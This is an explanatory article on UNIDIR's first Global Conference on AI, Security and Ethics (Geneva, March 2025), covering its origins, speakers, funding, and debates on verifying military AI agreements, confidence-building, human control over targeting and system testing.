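# UNIDIR's first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics (Geneva, March 2025)

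## From a roundtable in Italy in 2024 to a conference in Geneva in 2025

The first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics was a two-day public meeting about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by armed forces and security services. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held it on 27 and 28 March 2025 at the Palais des Nations in Geneva and streamed it online. UNIDIR's event page, *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025*, calls it the inaugural edition, and the second followed in June 2026. A year before the Geneva conference, in March 2024, UNIDIR and Microsoft launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) at a meeting of experts in Bellagio, Italy. The conference took most of its agenda from that meeting.

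UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the UN, founded in 1980. It convenes meetings, trains diplomats, advises governments and publishes research. It cannot make rules for states, and what speakers say at its conferences does not commit governments. It is small, with 77 full-time staff, and 93 per cent of its funding in 2025 was voluntary (UNIDIR, 2026). All five permanent members of the Security Council were among the donors. This range of donors probably helps it put Chinese, Russian and Western speakers on one programme, which few hosts can do at present.

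### The Bellagio meeting

According to UNIDIR, participants at Bellagio came mainly from industry and research, with "select government representatives". The governments were there because a summit on the same subject was due in Seoul that September. The meeting aimed to review how armed forces and security services were already using AI and to pick the areas that most needed guidance. RAISE was meant to eventually cover security broadly, but the first meeting covered only military AI, which includes logistics, intelligence and decision support as well as weapons.

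The argument for involving companies was that they do much of the research and provide much of the funding. Gosia Loj, who helps run UNIDIR's technology programme, told the Geneva conference a year later that involving the technology community from the outset was "absolutely indispensable" (UN News, *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'*, 2025).

By the end of the meeting, the participants had settled on six priority themes. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024) sets out what should happen under each. Afina and Persi Paoli both work at UNIDIR, and both moderated panels in Geneva.

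The first theme was a shared knowledge base. Talks on autonomous weapons had shown that states would not agree on universal definitions and that arguing over them could delay everything else. The paper therefore proposed a "living" lexicon of how different states use words such as "autonomy" and "control", along with a taxonomy of risks. UNIDIR would then use both to separate the points on which states might agree from those better left to national policy.

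Trust-building came second, and the paper divided it into trust between states, trust in the technology and trust in the people who build and command it. It recommended that states publish their reading of how international law applies to military AI, and that those legal requirements be translated into technical ones that engineers can build to. It also called for evidence-based "red lines", ways to verify compliance, and tabletop exercises that bring officers and company staff together. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. An AI system can change after an army has fielded it, so a single check may not be enough, and the paper suggested repeating it throughout the system's life.

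The "human element" was the meeting's umbrella term for human control, judgment or oversight. The paper called for a study of where people improve a system's performance, where they make it worse, and how much supervision the law requires in tasks such as targeting. It also said that buyers should budget for training and oversight from the start.

The concern about data practices was bias. In some societies carrying a gun is ordinary, so a system trained on data from elsewhere could misjudge who is a lawful target. The recommendations were verifiable data standards, regular human rights impact assessments and a clear division of duties between governments and suppliers, including suppliers of off-the-shelf products.

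For life cycle management, they proposed procurement guidelines and gave unusual attention to the end of a system's life. A government might dispose of an ageing system by passing it to a new owner who knows little about its past use.

The last theme, destabilization, covered arms races, proliferation and disinformation. The paper proposed research into the causes, safeguards on technology transfer that would not shut out poorer countries, and norms for states and companies. Those norms could be a voluntary code or, "should there be appetite", a treaty.

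Most of the recommendations are for further studies, guidelines and forums. Under several of them, UNIDIR or RAISE would do the work and states and companies would be asked to pay for it. The recommendations are attributed to the group as a whole, so a reader cannot tell whether a company or a government pressed for a particular one.

### How military AI reached the General Assembly

For over a decade, the only established UN talks in this field dealt with lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. States hold those talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and still have not agreed on a legal definition of LAWS. *Benchmark I*, a later UNIDIR report on the conference by Afina and Mannsperger, credits a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special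 rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, with starting the discussion. The CCW talks leave out most of what armies do with AI, such as sorting intelligence or planning supplies.

Governments first took up that wider field outside the UN. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024. States run the summits, companies and academics lead some sessions, and the invited governments adopt an outcome document at the end. The Seoul document, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, encourages legal reviews, exchanges of information and confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding between states. Before the Seoul summit, the two host governments held five regional consultations with Chile, Costa Rica, Kenya, Singapore and Türkiye,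 according to UNIDIR's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024). The United States had issued its own Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI in November 2023 and was collecting endorsements. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* describes REAIM and the declaration as "incubators" for what the UN did next, though some states dispute that rules should come from such a forum.

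The General Assembly did not consider military AI until the session that opened in autumn 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Assembly had passed two resolutions on AI earlier that year, but both deliberately excluded the military. UNIDIR and Microsoft, which had run a session on the six Bellagio themes at the Seoul summit, presented RAISE in New York on 24 October to delegates of the First Committee, the Assembly's committee for disarmament. UNIDIR's *The roundtable for AI, security and ethics* (2024) lists a Kenyan defence official and a Dutch diplomat among the speakers.

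That session produced resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. North Korea and Russia cast the two votes against it in the earlier committee vote, according to UN press records. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to decommissioning. It asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the opportunities and dangers, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", and to report to the next session. It also invites views from industry, scientists, civil society and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Almost all its other provisions use the verb "encourages". The Assembly continued to address lethal autonomous weapons systems separately, adopting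 another resolution on them that same month by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

The deadline for submitting views fell only weeks after the Geneva conference, as Afina and Mannsperger note, so anyone drafting a submission could test arguments there on diplomats who were drafting theirs. The resolution had also encouraged UN bodies to convene such exchanges, provided that voluntary contributions funded them.

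### Who attended and who spoke

UNIDIR has published two different attendance figures. On 6 March 2025, three weeks before the event, UNIDIR (2025) announced that the conference would bring together "nearly 500" people, in the room and online. UNIDIR used the same number in an article written in the future tense and left it unchanged when it later put the article into the past tense, so the figure is a forecast rather than a count. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) gives a better figure of more than 500 participants in Geneva and another 6,000 online, and calls the conference the institute's best-attended event so far. On those numbers, the conference accounted for about seven in ten of the nearly 9,000 people who followed UNIDIR's four flagship conferences in 2025. The report does not define an online participant or break the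 total down by country or profession.

The agenda lists 53 people from outside UNIDIR who spoke or introduced a session, which fits the institute's description of "over 50 global experts".

| Group | Number | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| UN bodies | 9 | The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu; four people from the human rights office; staff of the telecommunication union, the development programme, the food agency and peace operations |
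| Ambassadors | 6 | China, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Pakistan, South Korea |
| Defence ministries and armed forces | 5 | Dutch and Singaporean defence ministries, Netherlands Defence Academy, Nigerian and Indonesian navies |
| Other government bodies | 4 | An assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates; officials or advisers from Denmark, the Philippines, and Trinidad and Tobago |
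| Companies | 7 | Microsoft, Google, Advai (two speakers), Comand AI, Hitachi America, Volvo Cars |
| Universities, research institutes and non-profit bodies | 21 | Among them Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the Diplomatic Academy of Russia, Columbia University, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and the Red Cross |
| No affiliation given | 1 | |

The conference kept the names of five of the six Bellagio themes and changed "building a knowledge base" to "knowledge and capacity building". Sessions covered destabilization, life cycle management and data practices on Thursday, and the human element, knowledge and trust on Friday. A panel of UN leaders opened the first day, and a panel of technology leaders opened the second. The six ambassadors shared the closing panel on Friday. The individual sessions received little outside press coverage. *UAE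 participates at 'Global Conference on AI, Security, and Ethics' in Geneva*, an agency story in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, confirms that the Emirati minister took part.

The agenda names no US or British government official, though speakers came from American companies and universities. Russia's one speaker, Vadim Kozyulin, came from the academy that trains its diplomats, not from its mission in Geneva. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only China and France had a serving diplomat on stage. The agenda lists no speaker from a Ukrainian or Israeli institution, although Afina and Mannsperger write that people at the conference saw recent conflicts as testing grounds for military AI. It also lists no speaker from the large arms manufacturers.

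The agenda lists only speakers, so officials from any of these countries may have attended as audience members. Registration was open to all, according to UNIDIR's sign-up page. A notice from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025*, announced that its researcher Branka Marijan would attend, though she is not listed among the speakers.

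### How UNIDIR chose the talks and who paid

UNIDIR builds the programme mainly from an open call for abstracts. For 2025 it received more than 245 abstracts from authors of 53 nationalities. The agenda has 18 slots that the call could fill: 12 "deep-dives" of about half an hour and 6 "lightning talks" of five or ten minutes. Even if applicants filled all 18, no more than about 7 per cent of the abstracts led to a talk. Other authors showed posters outside the conference room.

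Five jurors helped review the abstracts: Alexi Drew of the Red Cross, Major Jamal Mohamed Hassan of Kenya's defence ministry, Calum Inverarity of the Open Data Institute, Michael Karimian of Microsoft and Magdalena Pacholska of the University of Haifa. UNIDIR says they judged in an independent capacity. The call for abstracts was open to anyone, but all five jurors are on the roundtable's undated membership list in UNIDIR's *RAISE*, as are nine of the 53 outside speakers. Drew and Inverarity each introduced a session, and Karimian sat on the technology leaders' panel.

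Some of the funding came from the same sources. UNIDIR's *Call for Sponsorships* (2025) invited states, foundations, companies and individuals to contribute any amount by 1 March. The money would pay for speakers' travel, particularly from the Global South, and for publicity and publications, and UNIDIR promised to name every supporter. Microsoft co-sponsored the conference. UNIDIR's technology programme, which organised it, also had support from France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, South Korea and Switzerland.

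The other named supporter was Advai, a British company that tests AI systems. Its chief executive, David Sully, joined the technology leaders' panel, and its head of defence, Ben Fawcett, gave a deep-dive on how technical validation, the service Advai sells, can reduce the risks of military AI. UNIDIR disclosed the support, and there is no evidence that Advai received either slot in return. The size of the support is unknown. UNIDIR's list of contributions for 2025 includes gifts as small as $620 but has no entry for Advai, so the help may have been in kind.

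Microsoft gave UNIDIR $250,000 in 2025, about 2 per cent of the institute's voluntary income but more than France, the United States, Russia or China gave. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2025) records almost $1.8 million from the United States in 2024, followed by a funding freeze in early 2025 that affected six staff positions. Over all of 2025, UNIDIR received about $150,000 from the United States and refunded it almost $300,000.

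## March 2025: trust, confidence-building and who should make the rules

The conference ended on Friday afternoon with a 90-minute panel of six ambassadors on trust between states. UN News reported that all six were asked what single action they would take to build trust between countries. Afina and Mannsperger summarise what the Chinese, Dutch, Pakistani and South Korean ambassadors said, but not what the French and Italian ambassadors said. Italy published its ambassador's statement. The nearest evidence for France is its 2025 written submission to the UN on military AI.

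### What the six governments wanted

Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, blamed distrust on export controls. Beijing sees restrictions on advanced technology as an attempt to contain China, and reported pressure on third countries to join in has reinforced that view. In response to the panel's question, Shen said states should "define a line of national security" for export controls. He was asking them to limit the controls, not abolish them.

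He argued that without trust, each major AI power would build its systems in isolation and without shared norms, and that rival technology blocs would weaken existing talks, including those on LAWS. He offered two principles from President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. Under "AI for Good", no single power should use AI to entrench its military superiority, and states should regulate military uses in tiers. "AI for All" rests on the claim that unequal development creates gaps in security, so wide access to AI helps to prevent conflict.

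Both principles suit a country that wants technology other countries withhold from it. Afina and Mannsperger do not record Shen offering any transparency measure in return. He made the same complaint to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025. In his *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, he cited a Chinese-sponsored resolution, adopted by the Assembly three times, that urges states to drop "excessive" export controls.

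Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands described trust as slow to build and fragile. He proposed that states share their methods for assessing risks and testing systems. A government can explain how it tests a system without handing the system over. He also wanted states to consider AI together with cyber, quantum and space technology.

South Korea's Song Si-jin said that diplomats could draw on their experience of arms control, but that rules designed for weapons of mass destruction might not fit AI. He wanted them to face the differences openly. Bilal Ahmad of Pakistan asked for broad representation across regions and levels of development, and for the inclusion of states with large military and technological capacity.

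Speaking for Italy, Bencini (2025) said in *Statement by Ambassador Leonardo Bencini* that there was outright "mistrust among relevant actors" and that only the multilateral system could overcome it. He argued that a single coherent framework would build trust by making the debate more predictable. He also described an existing monitoring scheme, which the G7 began under Italy's presidency in 2024 to track how companies apply its voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. Under the code, companies are expected to address chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but it does not bind armed forces.

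France's *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239* is closer to the Dutch position. It calls for confidence-building and risk-reduction measures suited to military AI, and for states to exchange good practice on testing, certification and legal reviews.

### Could states verify an agreement on military AI?

Ten minutes before the ambassadors' panel, Joon Baek of Columbia University gave a five-minute talk on lessons from the nuclear age. His subject was verification, which means checking that a state is keeping to a commitment. Afina and Mannsperger, in *Benchmark III*, UNIDIR's report on use cases, add detail to the summary in their governance report. Given the length of the talk, some of the detail is probably theirs. The argument runs as follows:

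1. Early nuclear weapons required scarce materials and knowledge that a few governments held, so those governments could restrict the supply. AI developers use widely available hardware, data that is mostly public or for sale and, in many cases, open-source models.
2. Nuclear activity leaves physical traces that outsiders can detect without the state's cooperation. AI capability leaves none. A machine that behaves intelligently may contain no AI, and a state that owns powerful chips may not be using them for military purposes.
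3. Inspectors would therefore need source code, training data and operating logs. No existing arms control arrangement is nearly so intrusive, and the major AI powers are not that open with each other.
4. Of the three ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and computing hardware), hardware is the easiest to track. Chips have serial numbers, few companies make them and export controls already cover them.
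5. Because inspection requires trust, states should begin with confidence-building measures, which could make verification possible later.

The Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun is a good example of the difficulty in the second step. It can target incoming missiles largely on its own, but it runs on an optimization algorithm that the Dutch defence ministry does not count as AI. David Sully of Advai, who once worked for the organization that monitors nuclear tests, had made a similar point that morning, calling international policing "the bit nobody wants to address".

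The first and fourth steps are in tension. Tracking chips will not control AI if capable systems run on widely available hardware, but it could help if only a few companies can make the chips that matter. Which of these applies depends on what an agreement covers. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced chips. A limit on training the largest models could make use of that bottleneck. Software that helps a drone recognise a vehicle needs far less computing power, so chip tracking would miss much of it. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, rejects the whole approach, arguing that AI is a general-purpose capability that states cannot count and cap as they do weapons.

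The claim that AI leaves no trace is roughly right for outside observers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes ways to check large-scale AI without relying on the chips themselves, including network taps, analogue sensors and whistleblower programmes. Installing taps and sensors requires access to the data centre, so the host state would have to agree. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) casts doubt on searches for secret data centres, because a state could hide AI chips among other computers. Searches may work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, and whistleblowers could reveal others.

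Baek's conclusion that trust must come first is harder to defend, since rivals want verification precisely because they distrust each other. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) starts from the opposite concern, that states could agree on AI rules but have no workable treaty because they could not check compliance. *We Need AI Treaties*, from the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, goes further and credits verification technology with making nuclear agreements possible between adversaries who could not trust each other's promises.

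Nuclear history does not settle the question. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from limiting the spread of weapons. On that account, the superpowers needed a shared interest more than trust. Another, by Ding, gives Baek some support. It examines American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, and finds that sharing complex technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing secrets.

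A check therefore probably requires more trust the more it reveals. Opening source code to a rival would take a great deal of trust, while counting chips in a known building would take less. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes using privacy-preserving checks in AI hardware to build trust, whereas Baek puts trust before verification.

Shen's complaint would also apply to chip tracking. Baek argues that export controls make chips easier to track, but those controls are among the ones China blames for the distrust. Hatz's review includes a precedent. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the UN in 1946, would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could easily see a chip register the same way if the governments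 running it also denied China chips. The register might also miss chips made in China, and export controls give China a reason to make more of them.

Chip tracking has a better chance of being accepted if states separate it from denying access to chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that countries examine each other's chip designs and test the finished chips, which would put the same duty on both sides. Hatz also describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate risky AI at home, share the benefits widely and restrict supplies to non-members. The proposal could address China's complaint only if China were a member. Afina and Mannsperger do not report any offer at the conference of access to chips in exchange for tracking.

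### Measures to take before verification

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued for a shared glossary. She said confusion persisted in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts because a single Chinese term covers both "AI safety" and "AI security". The two delegations also understood "automatic" and "autonomous" differently. In English, safety usually refers to accidents and malfunctions, and security to attackers or national defence, so two governments could agree to exchange information on "AI safety" and expect different things. The English text of CISS's *XIAO Qian Attends Academic Exchange on Artificial Intelligence in Geneva* (2025), a notice from Xiao's own centre at Tsinghua, uses "safety" where the conference's title has "security", calling the Geneva event a symposium on "Global AI Safety and Ethics".

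The Bellagio paper had already proposed a lexicon of this kind. A Chinese-English one would cost little and give away no secrets.

A second proposal concerned the disputed border between India and China. Naveen Kumar Samuel Kori, of the Centre for Public Policy and Good Governance, listed three kinds of AI under consideration there: drone surveillance of remote terrain, facial recognition, and software that predicts incidents from past data and sensor readings. Any of them could mistake a civilian or a harmless crossing for a threat, in a place where a small incident may start a clash. Kori proposed a bilateral body to deal with technical and legal issues with AI at the border. It could begin by dealing with incidents and later serve as a step towards wider agreements.

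No Indian official was on the programme, and Afina and Mannsperger record no reply from Shen. The region soon had a stronger reason for such a channel, but between India and Pakistan, which fought a brief conflict in May 2025. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Pakistan's defence minister later claimed in a UN debate that this was the first conflict in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another.

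The third measure was track-2 dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from rival states. Guangyu Qiao-Franco of Radboud University rejected the assumption that competition between China and the United States rules out cooperation on AI. Afina and Mannsperger add that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, because governments that expect failure miss chances to cooperate.

Her main evidence was the November 2024 understanding between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Afina and Mannsperger write that it emerged "at least in part" from informal dialogue. They attribute this to Qiao-Franco and cite a Reuters report on the understanding and a Brookings Institution article on its dialogue with Tsinghua. They do not say which participant carried the idea to either government, or when. The link is plausible, since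 experts in such talks often advise officials, but the two governments could have reached such a general commitment without them, so the claim is best treated as one scholar's assessment. The understanding has no provision for checking compliance, so it shows that rivals can make a promise before they can verify it, but not whether they will keep it.

UNIDIR had been working on confidence-building measures for AI since 2022. In October 2023 it joined Carnegie Europe in a closed roundtable of 29 scholars, experts and policymakers, described in EU Cyber Direct's *Navigating the International and European Governance of Military AI*. In one session, participants discussed how such measures might emerge from single governments, from governments acting together, or from governments working with industry. The three experts who opened the session came from a Danish university, the Dutch mission to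 NATO and the EU's diplomatic service. The Geneva conference brought in Chinese and Indian speakers and produced three proposals that were more specific, but none had a timetable or a government committed to carrying it out.

### The UN or REAIM

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the conference that only the UN could offer inclusive, transparent and equitable discussions. She said that countries without advanced AI had to take part and that the UN already had suitable formats, such as open-ended working groups and scientific panels. Song defended the REAIM summits, which his country had co-hosted, as an incubator for ideas and for "gradual norm development".

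Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy objected that REAIM does not include every state. He argued that states left out of a negotiation still have the motive and standing to contest its results, and may reopen questions the UN has already settled. He wanted all militarily capable states included, whatever their political differences. The argument is reasonable, but the Russian government had opposed resolution 79/239, which brought military AI into the one forum where every state has a seat. Kozyulin was not speaking for the government.

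Bencini criticised all the existing arrangements. He said the LAWS talks cover "only a fraction" of military AI, while REAIM and the US-led declaration are "too fragmented" and lack a clear institutional framework. He welcomed Pakistan's attempt to bring AI into the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, but admitted that its members had not reached consensus on the idea. The Conference is not universal either, as it has only 65 members. Bencini proposed instead an open-ended process created by a UN resolution and covering more than conventional weapons.

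France wanted a universal process that used the work from REAIM, and suggested the General Assembly's First Committee as a possible venue. It said that the participation of states that develop and use military AI was absolutely necessary, and therefore wanted decisions by consensus. It also opposed starting anything new before the mandate of the LAWS talks expired in 2026.

Much of this disagreement is about timing and voting rules. Song and France both saw REAIM as a source of ideas for wider use, and Bencini wanted to bring the separate strands together. The dispute over consensus is harder to resolve. Consensus reassures the major military powers that others cannot outvote them, but it also lets any one of them block a result, and the LAWS talks still lack even an agreed definition. REAIM's hosts can move faster because they choose whom to invite, but uninvited states have little reason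 to follow what REAIM produces. The forums did not merge in the months that followed. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that efforts grew inside and outside the UN during 2025.

### A seat without the means to judge the technology

Several speakers argued that a place in the talks would do little for states that cannot evaluate AI themselves. Jason Dass, from the attorney general's office of Trinidad and Tobago, said that small states mostly buy security technology and so depend on foreign developers' choices. He also said that when surveillance tools pass from armies to police forces, courts must decide whether to admit facial-recognition matches as evidence, a problem that military talks rarely cover. Dass warned that training lawyers and engineers achieves little unless political leaders have authorised a policy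 for them to apply.

Baudouin Ngah Akoh of the UN Development Programme described a similar gap in Africa. Security forces there reportedly use drones, surveillance systems and predictive software against armed groups, and facial recognition against urban crime, but research on the ethics of these tools has little funding. Akoh wanted African states to have the knowledge and staff to shape the rules, rather than merely be included. He advised outside bodies to work through the African Union and regional blocs. Moses Khanyile of Stellenbosch University asked for investment in data centres and digital capacity to connect African talent to the global industry.

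Francisco Rodríguez of the research institute FLACSO Ecuador said Latin America's problem was secrecy. Confidentiality clauses in development and procurement contracts prevent independent researchers from learning what systems exist or how they work, so rules that rely on companies' voluntary disclosure may fail. He also reported that the region's military and defence companies see an emerging market in which they can build systems for their own needs and keep human judgment in the chain of command. They do not see themselves as catching up with richer countries.

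Conditions can differ almost as much within a region. Bagus Jatmiko of the Indonesian navy pointed to a gap of more than 60 places between the highest- and lowest-ranked South-East Asian states in global indices of AI development. A single set of regional rules would place very different demands on these states.

Pak Shun Ng of Singapore's defence ministry objected to the kind of help on offer. He said that many training programmes cover only the risks of military AI, and that some lean towards calls for bans. He argued that states taught only about the dangers are given other people's conclusions and cannot weigh the benefits for themselves. He thought the main audience should be policymakers, commanders and diplomats, with specialists explaining technical and legal material to them. Singapore has its own principles for military AI (responsible, reliable, robust and safe) and an interest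 in keeping its options open. But his point also applies to states that would prefer strict limits, because a government that cannot assess its own systems cannot judge whether another government's systems comply with an agreement.

Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, offered a different answer to dependence on suppliers. He preferred joint development to buying a finished product and adding safeguards afterwards. The country's first remote-sensing satellites came from a partnership with South Korea in which both sides exchanged intellectual property and created more together. Its nuclear programme, built with South Korean and American partners, included extensive transparency and verification. The Emirates works with partners in rival blocs if the arrangements protect its sovereignty, its institutional credibility and its partners' trust. A buyer that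 helps develop a product knows more about what it is getting, but joint development takes money and bargaining power that most of the states Dass and Akoh described do not have.

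## March 2025: human control, testing and accountability

A state that buys or helps build a military AI system has to decide what its own people will still do. UN Secretary-General António Guterres took the strictest position on this in Geneva. In his message for the opening, published by UNIDIR (2025), he said humans "must always retain control over decision-making functions". He also said, without naming any conflict or system, that AI applications in recent conflicts had defied international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, and had harmed civilians.

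According to UN News, Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office believes that turning legal judgments into software is no easier than when Heyns wrote his 2013 report. These judgments depend on context. For example, a commander has to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage of an attack, so the same expected harm may be lawful in one attack and unlawful in another.

Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR argued that existing treaties and customary law contain "no specific and precise obligation" to keep a human element. States and individuals remain responsible for buying, deploying and using a system, whether or not it uses AI. In her view, the useful question is what people must do for the system's use to comply with the law. Afina and Mannsperger also record an unattributed argument that people can be a liability because people commit the violations.

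Guterres was describing the rule he wants and Afina the current rule, so both can be right. Guterres has also called for a treaty banning LAWS that operate without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, which would add little if the law already explicitly banned them. But even without an explicit rule, an army is not free to remove people. If software cannot make the judgments Hicks described, the law in practice requires people to make them. The argument that people are a liability also needs evidence, because violations by soldiers do not show that machines would commit fewer.

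Jovana Davidovic of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) argued that an army can preserve "appropriate human intention" even if no person is "the final presser of the button". This is somewhat persuasive for fast operations, where an operator with seconds to approve each recommendation may add less human control than a commander who has restricted a weapon to one area, one hour and one type of target.

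In *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that one standard will not suit every weapon. Because it is uncertain how autonomous weapons will behave, they would require higher levels of human control by default and allow exceptions only by international agreement. They also want people to act as a fail-safe in every case. A commander's intention is not enough for that, because an order that was sound when given can go out of date, and the commander then needs some way to stop the attack.

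Paolo Benanti of the Pontifical Gregorian University wanted the ethical debate to take place before deployment. He argued that deploying a technology redistributes power and risk, and that changing a system costs far more once armies have built it into their doctrine and procurement.

### Why, in what form and at which stage

Davidovic proposed that any rule requiring human involvement should answer three questions:

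- Why is a person needed? The reason could be safety, attributing responsibility, respecting human dignity or keeping institutions stable.
- In what form? A person can have control (the power to intervene), exercise judgment about a particular decision, or deliberate. The system can also stay true to a person's intent.
- At which stage? Targeting runs from the commander's intent through developing and validating targets, analysing capabilities and carrying out the mission to assessing the strike.

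She said policy documents had moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", partly because the newer phrase suits states that resist limits on their operations. Neither phrase answers the three questions.

As an illustration, take an invented decision-support tool that combines drone video, intercepted calls and patrol reports, then ranks buildings as possible weapons stores. The answers change with the purpose:

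| Why | Form | Stage | What the army would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Judgment | Target validation | An analyst with the original video, enough time and the authority to reject the ranking |
| Responsibility | Control | Mission execution | A named officer who knows the tool's error rate and can stop the strike |
| Dignity | Deliberation | Before mission execution | A commander who considers whether the attack justifies the deaths it may cause |
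| Institutional stability | Intent | Commander's intent and post-strike assessment | A comparison of what the commander wanted with what the army struck |

An army ordered only to ensure "human oversight" could pick the least demanding row. The purposes can also conflict. For example, civilians may enter the building while a person deliberates.

Davidovic developed the argument in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025), which builds directly on conversations at the conference, according to PRIO (2025). She also has a commercial connection to the subject as chief ethics officer of BABL AI, a company that audits and certifies AI systems (Werner, 2025). Auditors can check specific requirements more easily than vague ones.

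Her later work is more pessimistic about tools like the one in the table. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, considers agents that run on large language models. Such an agent chooses which data to collect and when to consult a person. It also interprets the commander's order, splits it into smaller goals and reorders them as conditions change. She argues that neither the commander's intention nor the developer's can then explain why the army hit one target and not another. She compares a person who approves such a strike to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because a police officer left out the alibi.

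The comparison also shows that the problem is older than AI, since commanders have always relied on what their staff passed on, but an investigator can question a staff officer. Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. She recommends limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome, tests of people and machines working together, and some safeguards that the language model does not interpret. She warns against relying mainly on human control where it cannot work. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, still argues for meaningful human control by the US Defense Department.

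During her talk in Geneva, Davidovic polled the audience on a scenario in which AI-enabled targeting harms civilians. Afina and Mannsperger report that participants thought responsibility would most likely rest with more than one actor, but they give neither the vote shares nor the number of voters. They add that spreading responsibility across designers, buyers and commanders is not a way of evading it. That is true only if someone has recorded what each party did, because otherwise each can blame the others.

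### What a test can show

Ben Fawcett of Advai divided technical validation into three kinds of test. Afina and Mannsperger describe them in *Benchmark II*, UNIDIR's report on technology at the conference. Reliability tests check whether a system performs as claimed. Robustness tests check whether it still performs acceptably on inputs unlike its training data. Security tests check whether it resists deliberate attack.

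Suppose a system has to recognise tanks in drone video. It may reach its claimed accuracy on clear summer footage but fail in snow. Retraining could fix this and still leave the system open to an enemy who paints a pattern that makes the system mistake a tank for a lorry. A system that handles both snow and painted patterns may still fall short of its claimed accuracy in every season.

An attacker could slow commanders down without making the system fail outright, by making them doubt its output. One false detection could also spread through allied intelligence networks before anyone noticed. Fawcett wanted developers to test throughout the process, as engineers do with bridges, because faults found at the end are hard to fix. Advai would gain business from testing at every stage, but the engineering argument holds regardless of who does the testing.

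Arnaud Valli of Comand AI raised the problem of armies combining systems from different companies and countries. Even if each system has passed its own tests, commanders may not be able to predict how the systems will behave together.

Simon Polichinel von der Maase and Alexa Timlick of PRIO started with a system that performed well. It forecast conflicts accurately, but its intended users did not trust it, and no performance figures changed their minds. The two researchers concluded that the users were right, because they could not examine how the system worked or might fail. Their framework, Auditable, Controllable, Transparent and Secure (ACTS), also draws on three failures elsewhere:

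- Hidden automation and missing safeguards in flight-control systems undermined human judgment, with fatal results.
- A financial trading operation installed a software update on seven of eight servers and began live trading without an automated check that the installation was complete. The result was catastrophic within 45 minutes.
- A public health forecast was accurate at first but later ran 140 per cent too high, predicting 2.4 cases for every real one. Its users lost trust and abandoned it.

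Developers make a system auditable by documenting its data, model versions and performance, and by continuing to check it after deployment. Such checks could have caught the health forecast's errors earlier. A person can always halt or correct a controllable system, and staff practise doing so in exercises. A transparent system gives users information they can act on, as a car's dashboard does and the flight controls did not. A secure system promptly raises the alarm when something is wrong, such as a server missing the update.

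None of the three failures was military, and a missed server is an ordinary software error. The failures support the view that AI needs ordinary engineering discipline, but they do not show that ACTS would provide it. Afina and Mannsperger report no trial of the framework. PRIO has an interest in how people receive such work, and its account of the conference lists tools from its VIEWS team among those "leading the way".

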